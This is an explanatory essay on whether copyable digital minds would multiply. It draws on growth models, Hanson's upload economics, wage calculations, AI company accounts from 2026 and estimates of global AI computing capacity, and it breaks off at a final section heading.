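# Whether a world with few minds is unstable once minds can copy and extend themselves

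## What the claim says and what it assumes

Several writers on artificial intelligence and the long-run future have argued that a world with few minds is unstable. They argue that once people can build minds in factories or copy them between computers, the number of minds will grow until something physical stops it. A mind here means any system, biological or artificial, that can do the range of thinking work a skilled person does. A digital mind is one that runs on computers, either an engineered AI or an emulation of a particular human brain, usually called an upload. The argument concerns work, costs and numbers, and it does not depend on whether the machines are conscious.

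Intelligent matter, meaning matter that is running a mind, is at present a tiny part of the Earth. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg, according to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy needs, so eight billion brains weigh roughly 11 million tonnes. The Earth's mass is 6 × 10^24 kg, so intelligent matter makes up about 2 parts in 10^15 of it. Its share of energy is larger. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives the brain's consumption as about 20 watts, or 1.6 × 10^11 watts for eight billion brains. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, puts human energy use on the scale of 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts. All human thought therefore runs on power equal to less than 2 percent of human energy use and less than a millionth of that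 sunlight.

Minds might be rare only temporarily, because they can take part in making more of themselves. Their rarity alone doesn't show that they will become common. Gold is also rare, but we don't expect it to become common, since it can't help make more gold.

### What "unstable" means

A state is unstable if a small departure from it grows instead of dying out. A pencil standing on its point is in such a state; a pencil lying on a table is not. For a population of digital minds the condition fits in one line. Let N be their number, b the rate at which each existing mind gives rise to new copies, and d the rate at which minds drop out because their hardware fails or their owners switch them off. Then

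dN/dt = (b − d)N

and N grows exponentially if b is larger than d, with a doubling time of about 0.69/(b − d). Suppose each mind's earnings pay for one new copy a year while a fifth of all copies drop out. The population doubles every ten months or so, and a million digital minds pass eight billion in about eleven years. If each mind pays for a new copy only every four years, the same growth takes 180 years. If it pays for one every ten years, losses exceed gains and the million shrinks by half every seven years.

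The sign of b − d determines whether the transition happens, and its size determines how fast. Even if growth would be slow, the transition still happens as long as b − d is positive. The equation treats b and d as constant, but they will not stay constant. Copies compete for the same work and electricity, so b should fall as N rises. The equation therefore describes how a departure begins but not where it ends.

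The world so far looks metastable rather than unstable. A metastable state survives small disturbances but not those above a threshold. Very clean water can stay liquid several degrees below freezing because a tiny ice crystal in it melts back, but a crystal above a certain size grows until all the water is ice. Knowledge of how to build a mind corresponds to temperature. As long as nobody has it, b is zero and no quantity of computers makes a difference, just as no crystal survives in warm water. Once somebody has it, scale may still matter. A hundred robots cannot make their own chips, steel and motors, so without human industry a small colony would wear out, while a large enough one might renew and enlarge itself.

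Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares economic growth to a nuclear chain reaction. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. A lump of uranium below the critical mass loses neutrons faster than fission makes them, so it doesn't explode, but a somewhat larger lump can. Experience with the smaller lumps doesn't show what the larger one will do, and Binder thinks the long record of modest economic growth may be no better a guide to an economy that builds its own workers. The analogy establishes only that such thresholds exist in nature. Economic data are needed to tell whether an economy has one, and Binder uses such data to estimate that fully automated production could double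 about once a year.

"Unstable" also has a looser use. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay series, *Most Important Century*, calls the present "unusual and unstable", meaning that its rate of growth cannot simply continue. What follows may be stagnation or collapse as easily as explosion. The claim about minds is narrower and more likely to be wrong, because it specifies one of those outcomes.

### Why human numbers have not run away

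Human minds make more human minds, and up to a point their number has grown as the equation predicts. Shulman noted that the Earth once held about 10 million people with stone hand axes and now holds eight billion, nearly ten doublings. But those doublings took a very long time. Population now grows by about 1 percent a year, which would double it in about seventy years, and in many rich countries people now have too few children to replace themselves.

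Part of the reason is delay, because somebody has to feed, house and school a worker for about twenty years before the worker can do skilled work. The other part is ownership, because the parent pays for those years but the wages go to the child. An employer who could make a fortune with another thousand engineers can only outbid other employers for the engineers who already exist. Greater demand for engineers therefore raises their wages at once and their number, if at all, a generation later.

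That slowness also limits how many machines get built. Shulman explains that each new factory is worth less when there are fewer workers to put in it, so investors stop building long before they run out of ore or sunlight. Binder describes the same limit by saying that "you cannot manufacture new workers."

The economist Robin Hanson doubted in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that even human numbers are stable in the long run. He reasoned that if children inherit their parents' values, the values that favour large families should prevail after enough generations, and that today's small families are a temporary result of an environment that has changed faster than evolution can follow. On this view the human population is unstable but changes slowly. Uploads would multiply without this delay, since a copy needs no upbringing or training and can start work immediately.

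### Moravec's early statement

Most of the argument had been written down by 1978, in Hans Moravec's *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, estimated that a typical computer of the day had a millionth of the human brain's power. He observed that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s and concluded, by analogy with the pace of evolution, that truly smart machines ought to exist by 2010.

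He expected intelligent machines, however benevolent, to be "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche." They would cost less than people to produce and maintain, so the same resources could support more of them, and multitudes of them would design cheaper and smarter successors. In space, where keeping a human alive requires massive machinery, he pictured solar-powered factories in the asteroids. These would mine metal, turn it into robots and use the robots to build more factories. He noted that such a system grows exponentially if it reproduces faster than it wears out, which is the condition b > d. The human population need not shrink for this to happen; the machines just multiply faster. The essay ends with a civilisation spreading outwards from the sun, "converting non-life into mind."

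Moravec also asked why anyone would allow it. He answered that societies are under evolutionary pressure and that "those that can sustain the most rapid expansion dominate sooner or later." He argued that if the United States alone gave up the technology, it would lose to the Soviet military or to its trading partners.

Moravec's forecast of 2010 failed, but the rest of his argument does not depend on it. His treatment of restraint has a more serious gap. He argued that if all of humanity gave up the technology and stopped growing, a virus, an asteroid or some other accident would eventually destroy the species. That is a reason to regret a worldwide halt, but it does not rule out a halt that lasts a very long time.

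### The five premises

Taken apart, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. Copying a mind is cheap.
2. A copy earns more than it costs.
3. Minds can make the hardware that further minds need.
4. Usable energy and materials remain.
5. Nobody stops it.

The premise about earnings determines whether b − d is positive or negative. If a copy earns less than it costs to run, owners switch copies off, even if new ones are easy to make. The price of making a copy mainly affects the speed of growth. A copy that takes ten years to earn back its price still produces growth, though slowly, provided it lasts longer than ten years.

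The hardware premise matters for both. If it fails, and mines, chip factories and power stations still need human workers, digital minds could multiply for a while, but only as fast as a human workforce can build computers, and b would fall as that workforce reached its limit. If the premise holds, then according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, robots that can do every physical task can also make more robots, and the number of humans stops affecting the growth rate. The pace then depends on how long the whole set of machines takes to produce a second set.

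The resource premise matters least to whether the process starts. Human energy use would have to rise about 20,000-fold to equal the sunlight reaching the Earth, so the premise is easily met for many doublings, and only after that do resources limit growth. The restraint premise, by contrast, matters from the start, because an effective worldwide ban would hold b below d even if the other four premises were true.

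The premises depend on one another, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply. The more a copy earns above its cost, the more money there is to solve the hardware problem, and the more a government gives up by forbidding copies. Cheap copying can also create so many copies that the wage each can get falls.

### Three meanings of "dominate"

Moravec wrote that the fastest expanders dominate, and the word can refer to at least three quantities.

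The easiest threshold to reach is a share of all minds. Eight billion digital minds would make up half of all minds, and on hardware as efficient as the brain they would need 160 gigawatts, under 2 percent of present energy use. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human minds within a few doublings of an automated economy. But a headcount is a crude measure, because a mind running at ten times human speed does the work of ten, and it is unclear how many minds to count in a program that runs many conversations at once.

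Digital minds could vastly outnumber humans without taking nearly all income. "Computer" was once a human job, and as Shulman told 80,000 Hours, machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic without earning billions of times the old wages, because everything that arithmetic has to work with did not grow along with it. *Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021) derives conditions sufficient for human labour's share of income to fall to zero in the long run. Robots must be able to produce robots. Some households must be patient enough to keep the economy's saving above a fixed minimum, so that investment continues. And as people grow richer, the proportions in which they spread their spending over different goods must settle down, which limits how far workers can escape automation by moving to another sector. If people instead spent an ever larger part of their income on things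 they want from humans, the last condition would fail, and labour could keep a share of income.

The third quantity is the share of matter and energy that minds use. Minds could come to use most of the available energy while nearly all the planet remained rock. If all the sunlight reaching the Earth powered minds at 20 watts each, there would be 10^16 of them, more than a million for every person alive. At 1.4 kg each, they would make up only about 2 parts in a billion of the Earth's mass.

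### Who doubts it

Many economists expect bottlenecks, meaning inputs or tasks that production needs but that nobody can increase as fast as the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to this idea, which the growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call "weak links." In the figures Coey takes from their work, output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The near-term figure is very low, but it suggests only that b − d is small, and the figures still allow for an explosion in the next century.

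In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour, but they consider 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. They decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100. They have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win that bet and the claim about minds could still be true, either on a longer timetable or only as a claim about the number of minds.

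In the series of posts *AI industrial takeoff*, Binder contrasts economists, who expect a few percentage points of extra growth at best, with people closer to AI development, who expect something far more radical. The two groups still disagree. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), written from the sceptical side, suggests that they may differ less in what they believe about AI than in the beliefs they started with.

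Another doubt is whether people would choose to fill the world with digital minds, even if they could. Even Forethought, which considers full automation likely, grants that humans may choose not to automate all physical labour. The usual reply is that restraint is itself unstable. Binder, in the Forethought interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, and Shulman both argue that a place that permits the machines becomes rich and strong, which puts pressure on its neighbours to follow, so a small departure from the ban grows. This assumes that the others cannot or will not stop the first defector while it is still small.

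## Why it would pay to make one more mind

Whether digital minds multiply depends mainly on whether a copy earns more than it costs. Hanson examined this question for uploads in *If Uploads Come First*, and most of his reasoning also applies to engineered AI. He imagines one upload, a contract lawyer, who must decide whether to allow a copy of herself. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and someone else offers to pay for the copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, so the copy would have to start from scratch.

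Hanson argues that an upload might well agree to be copied if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. For that, the copy's wage has to cover some minimum standard of living. The copy can start in debt, because a lender can pay for its computer and artificial body and take repayment from its wages. Each upload therefore has a lowest expected income at which she would allow a copy, enough to cover upkeep, the loan and whatever comforts she considers essential.

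Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour and this upload would accept $5. She allows a copy. The copy has her memories and standards, so when a lender makes it the same offer, it accepts too. Copying continues until there are so many contract lawyers that the wage falls to $5. Lawyers who refuse to work for less than $50 can't prevent this, and they lose their clients. More lawyers are now at work than before, many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and copies of one woman make up a large fraction of the profession.

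Hanson thinks that "even a few" uploads willing to copy themselves are enough to fill the market, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Even if 999 uploads in a thousand refused, the remaining one could supply the copies. Refusal would prevent this only if everyone refused or somebody enforced it.

Hanson also names several things that would slow the process. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies. People learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which takes time even for a fast mind. A profession full of copies of one person may have few new ideas, though that matters less in contract law than in creative work. In a trade that no upload knows yet, somebody has to pay to train the first one. The family of copies might then recover that cost by charging well above the cost of an extra copy, as software companies do, and might decide centrally how many copies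 to make. Prices would stay high until a rival family learned the same trade. AI companies are in much the same position, since they spend heavily to train a model once and can then run as many copies as their computers can handle.

### What a copy costs and what it earns

If a $30,000 computer lasts four years and runs day and night, the hardware costs 86 cents an hour. If it draws 1 kilowatt, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 10 cents an hour. A mind that needed only this one machine would cost 96 cents an hour to run.

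If employers pay $30 an hour for a new mind's work, it earns back the price of a $30,000 machine in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop work. Binder calculates the same payback time for a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker. Shulman gave 80,000 Hours an example in which an AI chip at about the same price does work worth $100 an hour and pays for itself in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.

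This sum leaves out some costs, but most are small beside a $30 wage. Borrowing the $30,000 at 10 percent interest would add about 22 cents an hour. An upload who worked eight hours and rested for sixteen would cost $2.87 per working hour, because her computer has to run while she rests. If customers could use an engineered AI only one hour in four, each useful hour would cost $3.82. The amount of hardware each mind needs matters far more. A mind that needed 32 of these machines would cost more than $30 an hour, so nobody would pay to copy it for work that pays $30 an hour. Estimates of how much computing one mind needs differ by much more than a factor of 32.

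Shulman's extreme case is a machine as energy-efficient as the brain. At 20 watts, electricity for one mind costs a fifth of a cent an hour, or about $18 a year. If the mind works all 8,760 hours of the year at $100 an hour, it earns $876,000. Such efficiency is physically possible, because the brain achieves it, but it may not be possible to manufacture. Until energy becomes scarce, though, the price of chips matters more than their efficiency in deciding whether to make one more mind. If the hardware still cost $30,000, cutting its power use from 1,000 watts to 20 would lower the running cost only from 96 cents an hour to 86.

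Chip prices would rise if everyone wanted chips at once. Shulman points out that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. To recover the cost of all that plant from one year's sales, it would have to more than double its prices. A mind earning the $30 wage could absorb a much larger increase, because it would still cover its running cost if its computer cost $1 million. But the computer would then take its whole four-year life to pay for itself, and the gain from making minds would go mostly to the sellers of chips.

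### How far copying must go before it stops paying

Each new worker tends to lower the wage that the next one can get. How quickly this happens depends on what else the workers need. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for the output of an economy, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A L^a K^b

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is other capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is

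w = a A L^(a−1) K^b

If the labour exponent a is 0.7 and capital and technology are fixed, the wage is proportional to L^(−0.3), so doubling labour lowers it by 19 percent. For the wage to fall from $30 to the running cost of $0.96, a factor of 31, labour has to grow by a factor of 31^(1/0.3), or about 100,000.

That result depends heavily on an assumption built into the formula. Economists measure how easily producers can use more of one input in place of another by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 1, which is the Cobb-Douglas case, doubling the number of workers per machine halves the wage relative to the earnings of the machine. At 0.5 it cuts that ratio to a quarter. With an elasticity of 0.5, a labour weight of 0.7 and L = 1 at the start, the wage relative to its starting level is

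w/w₀ = 1/(0.7 + 0.3L)²

This falls to one thirty-first when L is about 16. The same calculation for other elasticities gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth of labour when the wage reaches $0.96 | Growth of output by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.8 | 340-fold | 22-fold |
| 1 | 100,000-fold | 3,100-fold |
| 2 | never, since the wage stays above $21 | no limit |

The parameter matters because below 1 the fixed capital sets a ceiling on output. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of workers could raise output only 3.3-fold. Once output is close to that ceiling, another worker adds almost nothing, and the wage collapses. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, and additional workers can always get more out of the same machines. At 2, workers can largely do without the machines.

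None of these values fits all work. A Cobb-Douglas economy would get 3,100 times as much output from the same lorries, factories and ports. That is hard to believe for freight but easier to believe for software or mathematics, where a mind needs little besides its own computer. The incentive to copy could therefore disappear early for minds that manage warehouses but last much longer for minds that write programs.

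Even a 16-fold increase in labour would take more digital minds than there are human workers. A digital mind that works all 8,760 hours of the year does as much as four or five people working 2,000 hours each, so a 16-fold increase takes between three and four digital minds per human worker. The 100,000-fold increase takes about 22,000 per worker.

Holding other capital fixed is the harshest assumption here, and Barnett drops it in the second half of his argument. AIs could also build factories and do research. If labour and capital grow in step and nothing else is scarce, the wage doesn't fall, and better technology could raise it for many years. Capital might lag for a while. Barnett notes that the world's stock of computing doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental task. The figures in the table are therefore best read as showing where a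 first burst of copying would pause until new factories raised the wage and made copying pay again.

Cheaper computers would also make room for more workers. If the price of the hardware halved, the running cost would fall to 53 cents. In the Cobb-Douglas case, that would make room for seven times as many workers as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit would rise only from 16-fold to 23-fold.

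In the long run, Barnett expects limited land and energy to hold wages down, as a limited number of factories does in the short run, because investment can't increase them. If land had an exponent of 0.1 in the production function, every joint doubling of labour and capital would lower the wage by about 7 percent. He guesses there is a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within twenty years, and a two-in-three chance within a hundred. In past centuries wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers who could not eat died and labour became scarcer. A digital mind needs only its hardware and electricity. A person competing with it for the same work at $0.96 an hour would earn about $1,900 in a 2,000-hour year.

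Some economists answer that people would always keep a comparative advantage in some kind of work, meaning they would give up less by doing it than machines would. Barnett accepts this but replies that it guarantees only that some job exists, and the job may pay too little to buy food. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

### Holding wages above cost

A government might try to keep wages from falling by setting a minimum wage for copies. Hanson argued against this in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias ("em" is his word for an emulated brain). If it costs $10 a year to create an em and the market wage is $100 a year, he wrote, many people will be tempted to run hidden ems as slaves. They could copy ordinary ems against their will into secret computers and torture them until they worked. Preventing this might require continually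 inspecting every object large enough to hold a computer. Hanson considers it far more robust to let wages fall to near subsistence, because a slave would then save its owner little.

He takes the reasoning from the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom. Krugman wrote that enslaving a man makes sense only if his free wage would be well above the cost of keeping him. Wages in crowded western Europe were so low by 1300 that serfdom had withered away. In sixteenth-century Russia, gunpowder opened the steppe to settlement, labour became scarce and the landowners bound the peasants to the land.

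With the figures used above, a hidden mind doing $30-an-hour work would bring its owner about $254,000 a year after running costs, so the temptation would be large. But the history doesn't show that such a gap must lead to slavery. Labour also became scarce in western Europe after the Black Death, and serfdom there kept declining. A subsistence wage wouldn't remove the temptation altogether either, because an owner who can deny a mind all rest and comfort still gets its work more cheaply than an employer who can't. Hanson's argument better supports the view that a minimum wage needs inspectors than the view that there should be no minimum.

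There is also a conflict between high wages and large numbers. The bioethicist James Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and in 2006 the two argued about it on a mailing list. In the published exchange, Hanson replied that uploads could earn much more than a copy costs only if somebody stopped most of the possible copies from being made. The production functions above support his claim. If a law kept the wage from falling below $15, half its starting level, labour in the Cobb-Douglas case could grow only tenfold instead of 100,000-fold, so the law would exclude 99.99 percent of the added labour. At an elasticity of 0.5 it would exclude about 91 percent. Whether that is a loss depends on whether minds that never come into existence matter, and Hanson and Hughes did not settle that.

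### Who collects the return

The six-week payback is an incentive only for someone who receives the $30. If a company owns the mind, as companies now own AI models, it gets the whole margin and doesn't need the mind's consent. The threshold for copying is then the running cost, which is lower than anything Hanson's lawyer would accept.

Where minds own themselves, a lender can take the owner's place. Hanson expects a large part of upload wages to go to loan repayments if uploads compete for loans and the law lets investors enforce them. Investors could lend to a whole family of copies, or refuse further loans to a family in which one copy had deliberately defaulted. People who held shares in the lending firms would grow richer even as their wages fell. Hughes owned mutual funds himself, but he thought most people had little confidence they would come out ahead, and he preferred a basic income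 guaranteed by the state.

Hanson suggests that, if politics demanded a remedy, uploads could be taxed and the money given to those who lost out. He presents this as much milder than a ban, since total wealth would still grow faster than without uploads. But the tax could severely limit the number of copies. A tax of $5 for each hour of a copy's work would raise the hourly running cost to $5.96. Copying would then stop after labour had grown about 220-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case and 5-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. Hanson also remarks that, counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

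If the law let each new mind keep its earnings and freed it from any debt to its maker, an investor would pay $30,000 and get nothing back. Makers of minds would be in the position of parents today, and few would make minds for profit. The incentive would shrink but not disappear, because the minds themselves might want copies. A self-owning mind that earned $30 an hour and spent a tenth of it on copying could pay for a new copy every fourteen months. If it spent a hundredth, it could pay for one about every eleven years. Both intervals are long compared with six weeks, but the number of minds would still grow.

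Other rights, such as a right to refuse work, may reduce the incentive to make more minds much less than a right to start life free of debt would. Shulman proposes as a bare minimum that people should not force AIs to work or create AIs that wish they had never existed. Hanson's lawyer meets this standard, since she agrees to be copied and expects the copy to be glad to exist. A company could also try to meet it by designing minds that like their work, though people could dispute whether liking the work counts as consent.

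The return may also go to customers. If several companies can make equally good minds, each will cut prices to win business until the price of an hour's work is close to the cost of running the mind that does it. The work would then be nearly free, and the companies would earn only a normal profit. They would still make more copies, as companies in any competitive industry expand output, until another copy would not cover its cost.

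### What AI companies earned in 2026

AI companies sell parts of a skilled worker's job, though not yet a replacement for the whole worker, and their accounts show whether the revenue covers the cost of computing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 when it applied to list its shares. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08 per dollar, with revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion.

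Within half a year, the computers went from earning less than they cost to earning twice their cost. That margin is still small compared with the $30 example, in which each dollar of running cost brings in $31. Current models may need far more computing for each hour's worth of skilled work than the example assumes, or competition may already have passed most of the gain to customers, and the accounts don't show which.

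*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter results, released in November, showed revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also cited $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Part of the return was therefore going to sellers of scarce computers, and part to customers who could choose another supplier.

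Whether to expand depends on what the next dollar of spending brings in, which an average over the whole business can hide. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19 percent to 15 percent. On those figures, its profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of sales added six or seven cents of profit. Expansion was still profitable, though barely, while Anthropic was buying much of its extra computing at the highest prices.

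The company is betting that the margin will recover. Nolan puts its spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, at about $895 billion, or some thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The original filing listed $630 billion of computing contracts, and Tully notes that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. These commitments show what Anthropic's managers expect, which is weaker evidence than earnings. Still, the growth up to October had used little outside money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. He also explains that its $80 billion paper loss in the first half of the year came from revaluing notes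 that convert into shares, because the shares had risen in value.

The price of AI work is harder to compare with the price of human work. Binder says that AI is typically far cheaper than people on tasks it can already do, such as transcription, routine translation and short one-off programs. Yet some employers now spend more on AI than on staff. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip designer Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees," according to Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*. Both can be true, because Binder compares prices for the same task while Catanzaro compares total bills, and a team that buys a lot of cheap work can still run up a large bill.

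That work may not be worth the money. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a senior Uber executive as saying that AI was not bringing clear productivity gains for its cost. Uber soon afterwards capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee a month. Landymore also suggests that AI companies were selling below cost to attract customers, in which case even the present bills would be less than the work costs to provide. Anthropic's accounts for that same quarter are evidence against this, because its revenue was twice its computing costs.

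Most software companies still spend little on AI. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz estimates in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (2026) that the top 1 percent of them spend $89,000 a year on AI for each engineer, while the median company spends $137. He puts the full cost of a senior engineer at $224,000. Anthropic is an exception, because he estimates that it spends 2.3 times its payroll on training and running its models. In the rest of the software market, even the top 1 percent spend less on AI than on the engineers who use it. At present AI mostly makes people more productive, and demand for it depends partly on how many people there are to direct it. Hanson's lawyer and her copies would not need anyone to direct them, and their numbers could grow until the wage fell to what the most willing of them would accept.

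## How many minds the world's computers could run

Copies can push the wage down to what the most willing of them will accept only if there are enough computers to run them all. A rough count takes one line:

N = C × s / f

Here N is the number of digital minds, C is the installed computing power in operations per second, s is the share of that power that owners devote to running minds, and f is the number of operations per second that one mind needs. An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Analysts know C to within a factor of about two. Owners choose s and can change it quickly. The most uncertain quantity is f, for which published estimates differ by a factor of 10^16.

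### The chips in use

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts computing power in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. A Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations a second counts as 2.3 H100s. Chip companies rarely disclose exact sales, so for most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

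According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year before. Only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes time. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports Epoch's July 2026 count of more than 60 very large data centres, finished or under construction. Together they come to 12 million H100-equivalents, or about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing, which implies a world total of about 44 million. This total is rough because the data centre count includes unfinished sites, while the 27 percent is a share of deployed chips. It is plausible, though, since 20 million growing 3.4-fold a year, Epoch's estimate of the trend, would have reached 41 million by the end of July.

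The total has grown faster than even some forecasters of rapid progress predicted. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to accompany a scenario of very fast AI development, predicted that the world would reach 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. If the total keeps tripling every year, it will get there around April 2027.

Only part of this computing runs finished models. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its chips to run them in 2025 and the rest for training and experiments. The share may be quite different elsewhere. The five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, and much of the remainder went to smaller companies' models, to image and sound generation, and to choosing which posts and advertisements people see. If running minds paid better than these other uses, owners could switch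 chips to it within days. That could raise the number of minds quickly, but only once, because a share of 44 percent can only slightly more than double before it reaches 100 percent.

Chips also run well below their rated speed. The 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI used for running models could in theory do 8 × 10^25 operations a day, but Epoch estimates that they did about 10^25, or 12 percent. If the world used the same share of its 44 million H100-equivalents for running minds as OpenAI used for running models, and ran them as efficiently, they would supply 4.6 × 10^21 useful operations a second.

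### How much computing a mind needs

For several years the standard figure for f came from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. In a shorter account, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, he wrote that 10^15 operations a second would "more likely than not" be enough to do what the brain does.

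One of Carlsmith's methods adds up the brain's signals. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate what one signal does, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith argued that the brain's other signalling processes would not add meaningfully to this.

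The table divides the computing capacity of the world's chips by several values of f. The middle column uses the 4.6 × 10^21 useful operations. The last column assumes that every chip runs minds at its full rated speed, which nobody achieves in practice.

| Operations per second for one mind | Minds at OpenAI's share and efficiency | Minds if every chip ran them at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low end of the synapse count) | 460 million | 9 billion |
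| 10^15 (Carlsmith's figure) | 4.6 million | 88 million |
| 10^17 (high end of the synapse count) | 46,000 | 880,000 |
| 10^18 (coarse upload) | 4,600 | 88,000 |
| 10^22 (detailed upload) | none | 9 |

The upload figures come from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, summarised in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which estimated the computing needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. The estimates for the three levels that participants in their workshop thought most plausible were 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations a second. An upload has to reproduce a particular brain, including mechanisms that may have nothing to do with thinking, while an engineered AI only has to do the work. Hanson's lawyer would therefore probably need far more computing than an AI that could do her job. If she needed 10^22 operations a second, all the AI chips on Earth could run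 nine copies of her.

The value of f also affects whether copying pays. If f is 10^17, one mind would occupy about 400 H100s at OpenAI's efficiency and would cost far more to run than a $30 wage.

Using the brain as a measure has two main weaknesses. First, Carlsmith's figure assumes software that can do a brain's work, and without it, having enough operations is no use. Second, memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a mind that needed all that storage would fill more than 1,200 of the chips even if half of one chip could do its arithmetic. Present AI models use much less memory, but it is not known whether a model that could do everything a skilled worker does would also need much less.

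### Counting work instead of operations

A newer method compares how much models write with how much people think, without considering the brain's wiring. Language models read and write in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing GPT-5's daily output by that figure gives about 80 million digital workers.

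That estimate treats a model's token as equal to a human's, which may be wrong. Epoch made a second estimate from software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed. For each hour that a task took a human programmer, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By that measure, OpenAI had between 2.4 and 24 million digital workers. Epoch combined the two approaches into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to 300 million.

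Carlsmith's figure gives only about 100,000 minds for the same chips. Part of the gap comes from working hours, since the 7 million work eight-hour days and the 100,000 never stop. If both counts include only minds that work round the clock, the gap is about twentyfold. Most of that remaining gap reflects how little computing GPT-5 uses per token. Epoch estimates 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so at the speed of human thought GPT-5 needs at most 5 × 10^12 operations a second, 1/200 of Carlsmith's figure.

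This low computing requirement applies only to work that GPT-5 can do. Anyone who had estimated the computing needs of a human mind from a pocket calculator would have concluded that a mind needs almost no computing. The token method measures f well for tasks that models already do well, but those may be the tasks that need the least computing. As models do harder work, their f could rise towards the brain figure or stay below it.

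At OpenAI's rate of 15 digital workers for each H100-equivalent that runs models, the world's chips could now support about 280 million digital workers. The corresponding range is 16 million to 12 billion. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reach numbers of a similar size from expected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They find that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) using today's most capable models, or possibly billions using cheaper ones.

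### Why copies of one mind are cheaper than different minds

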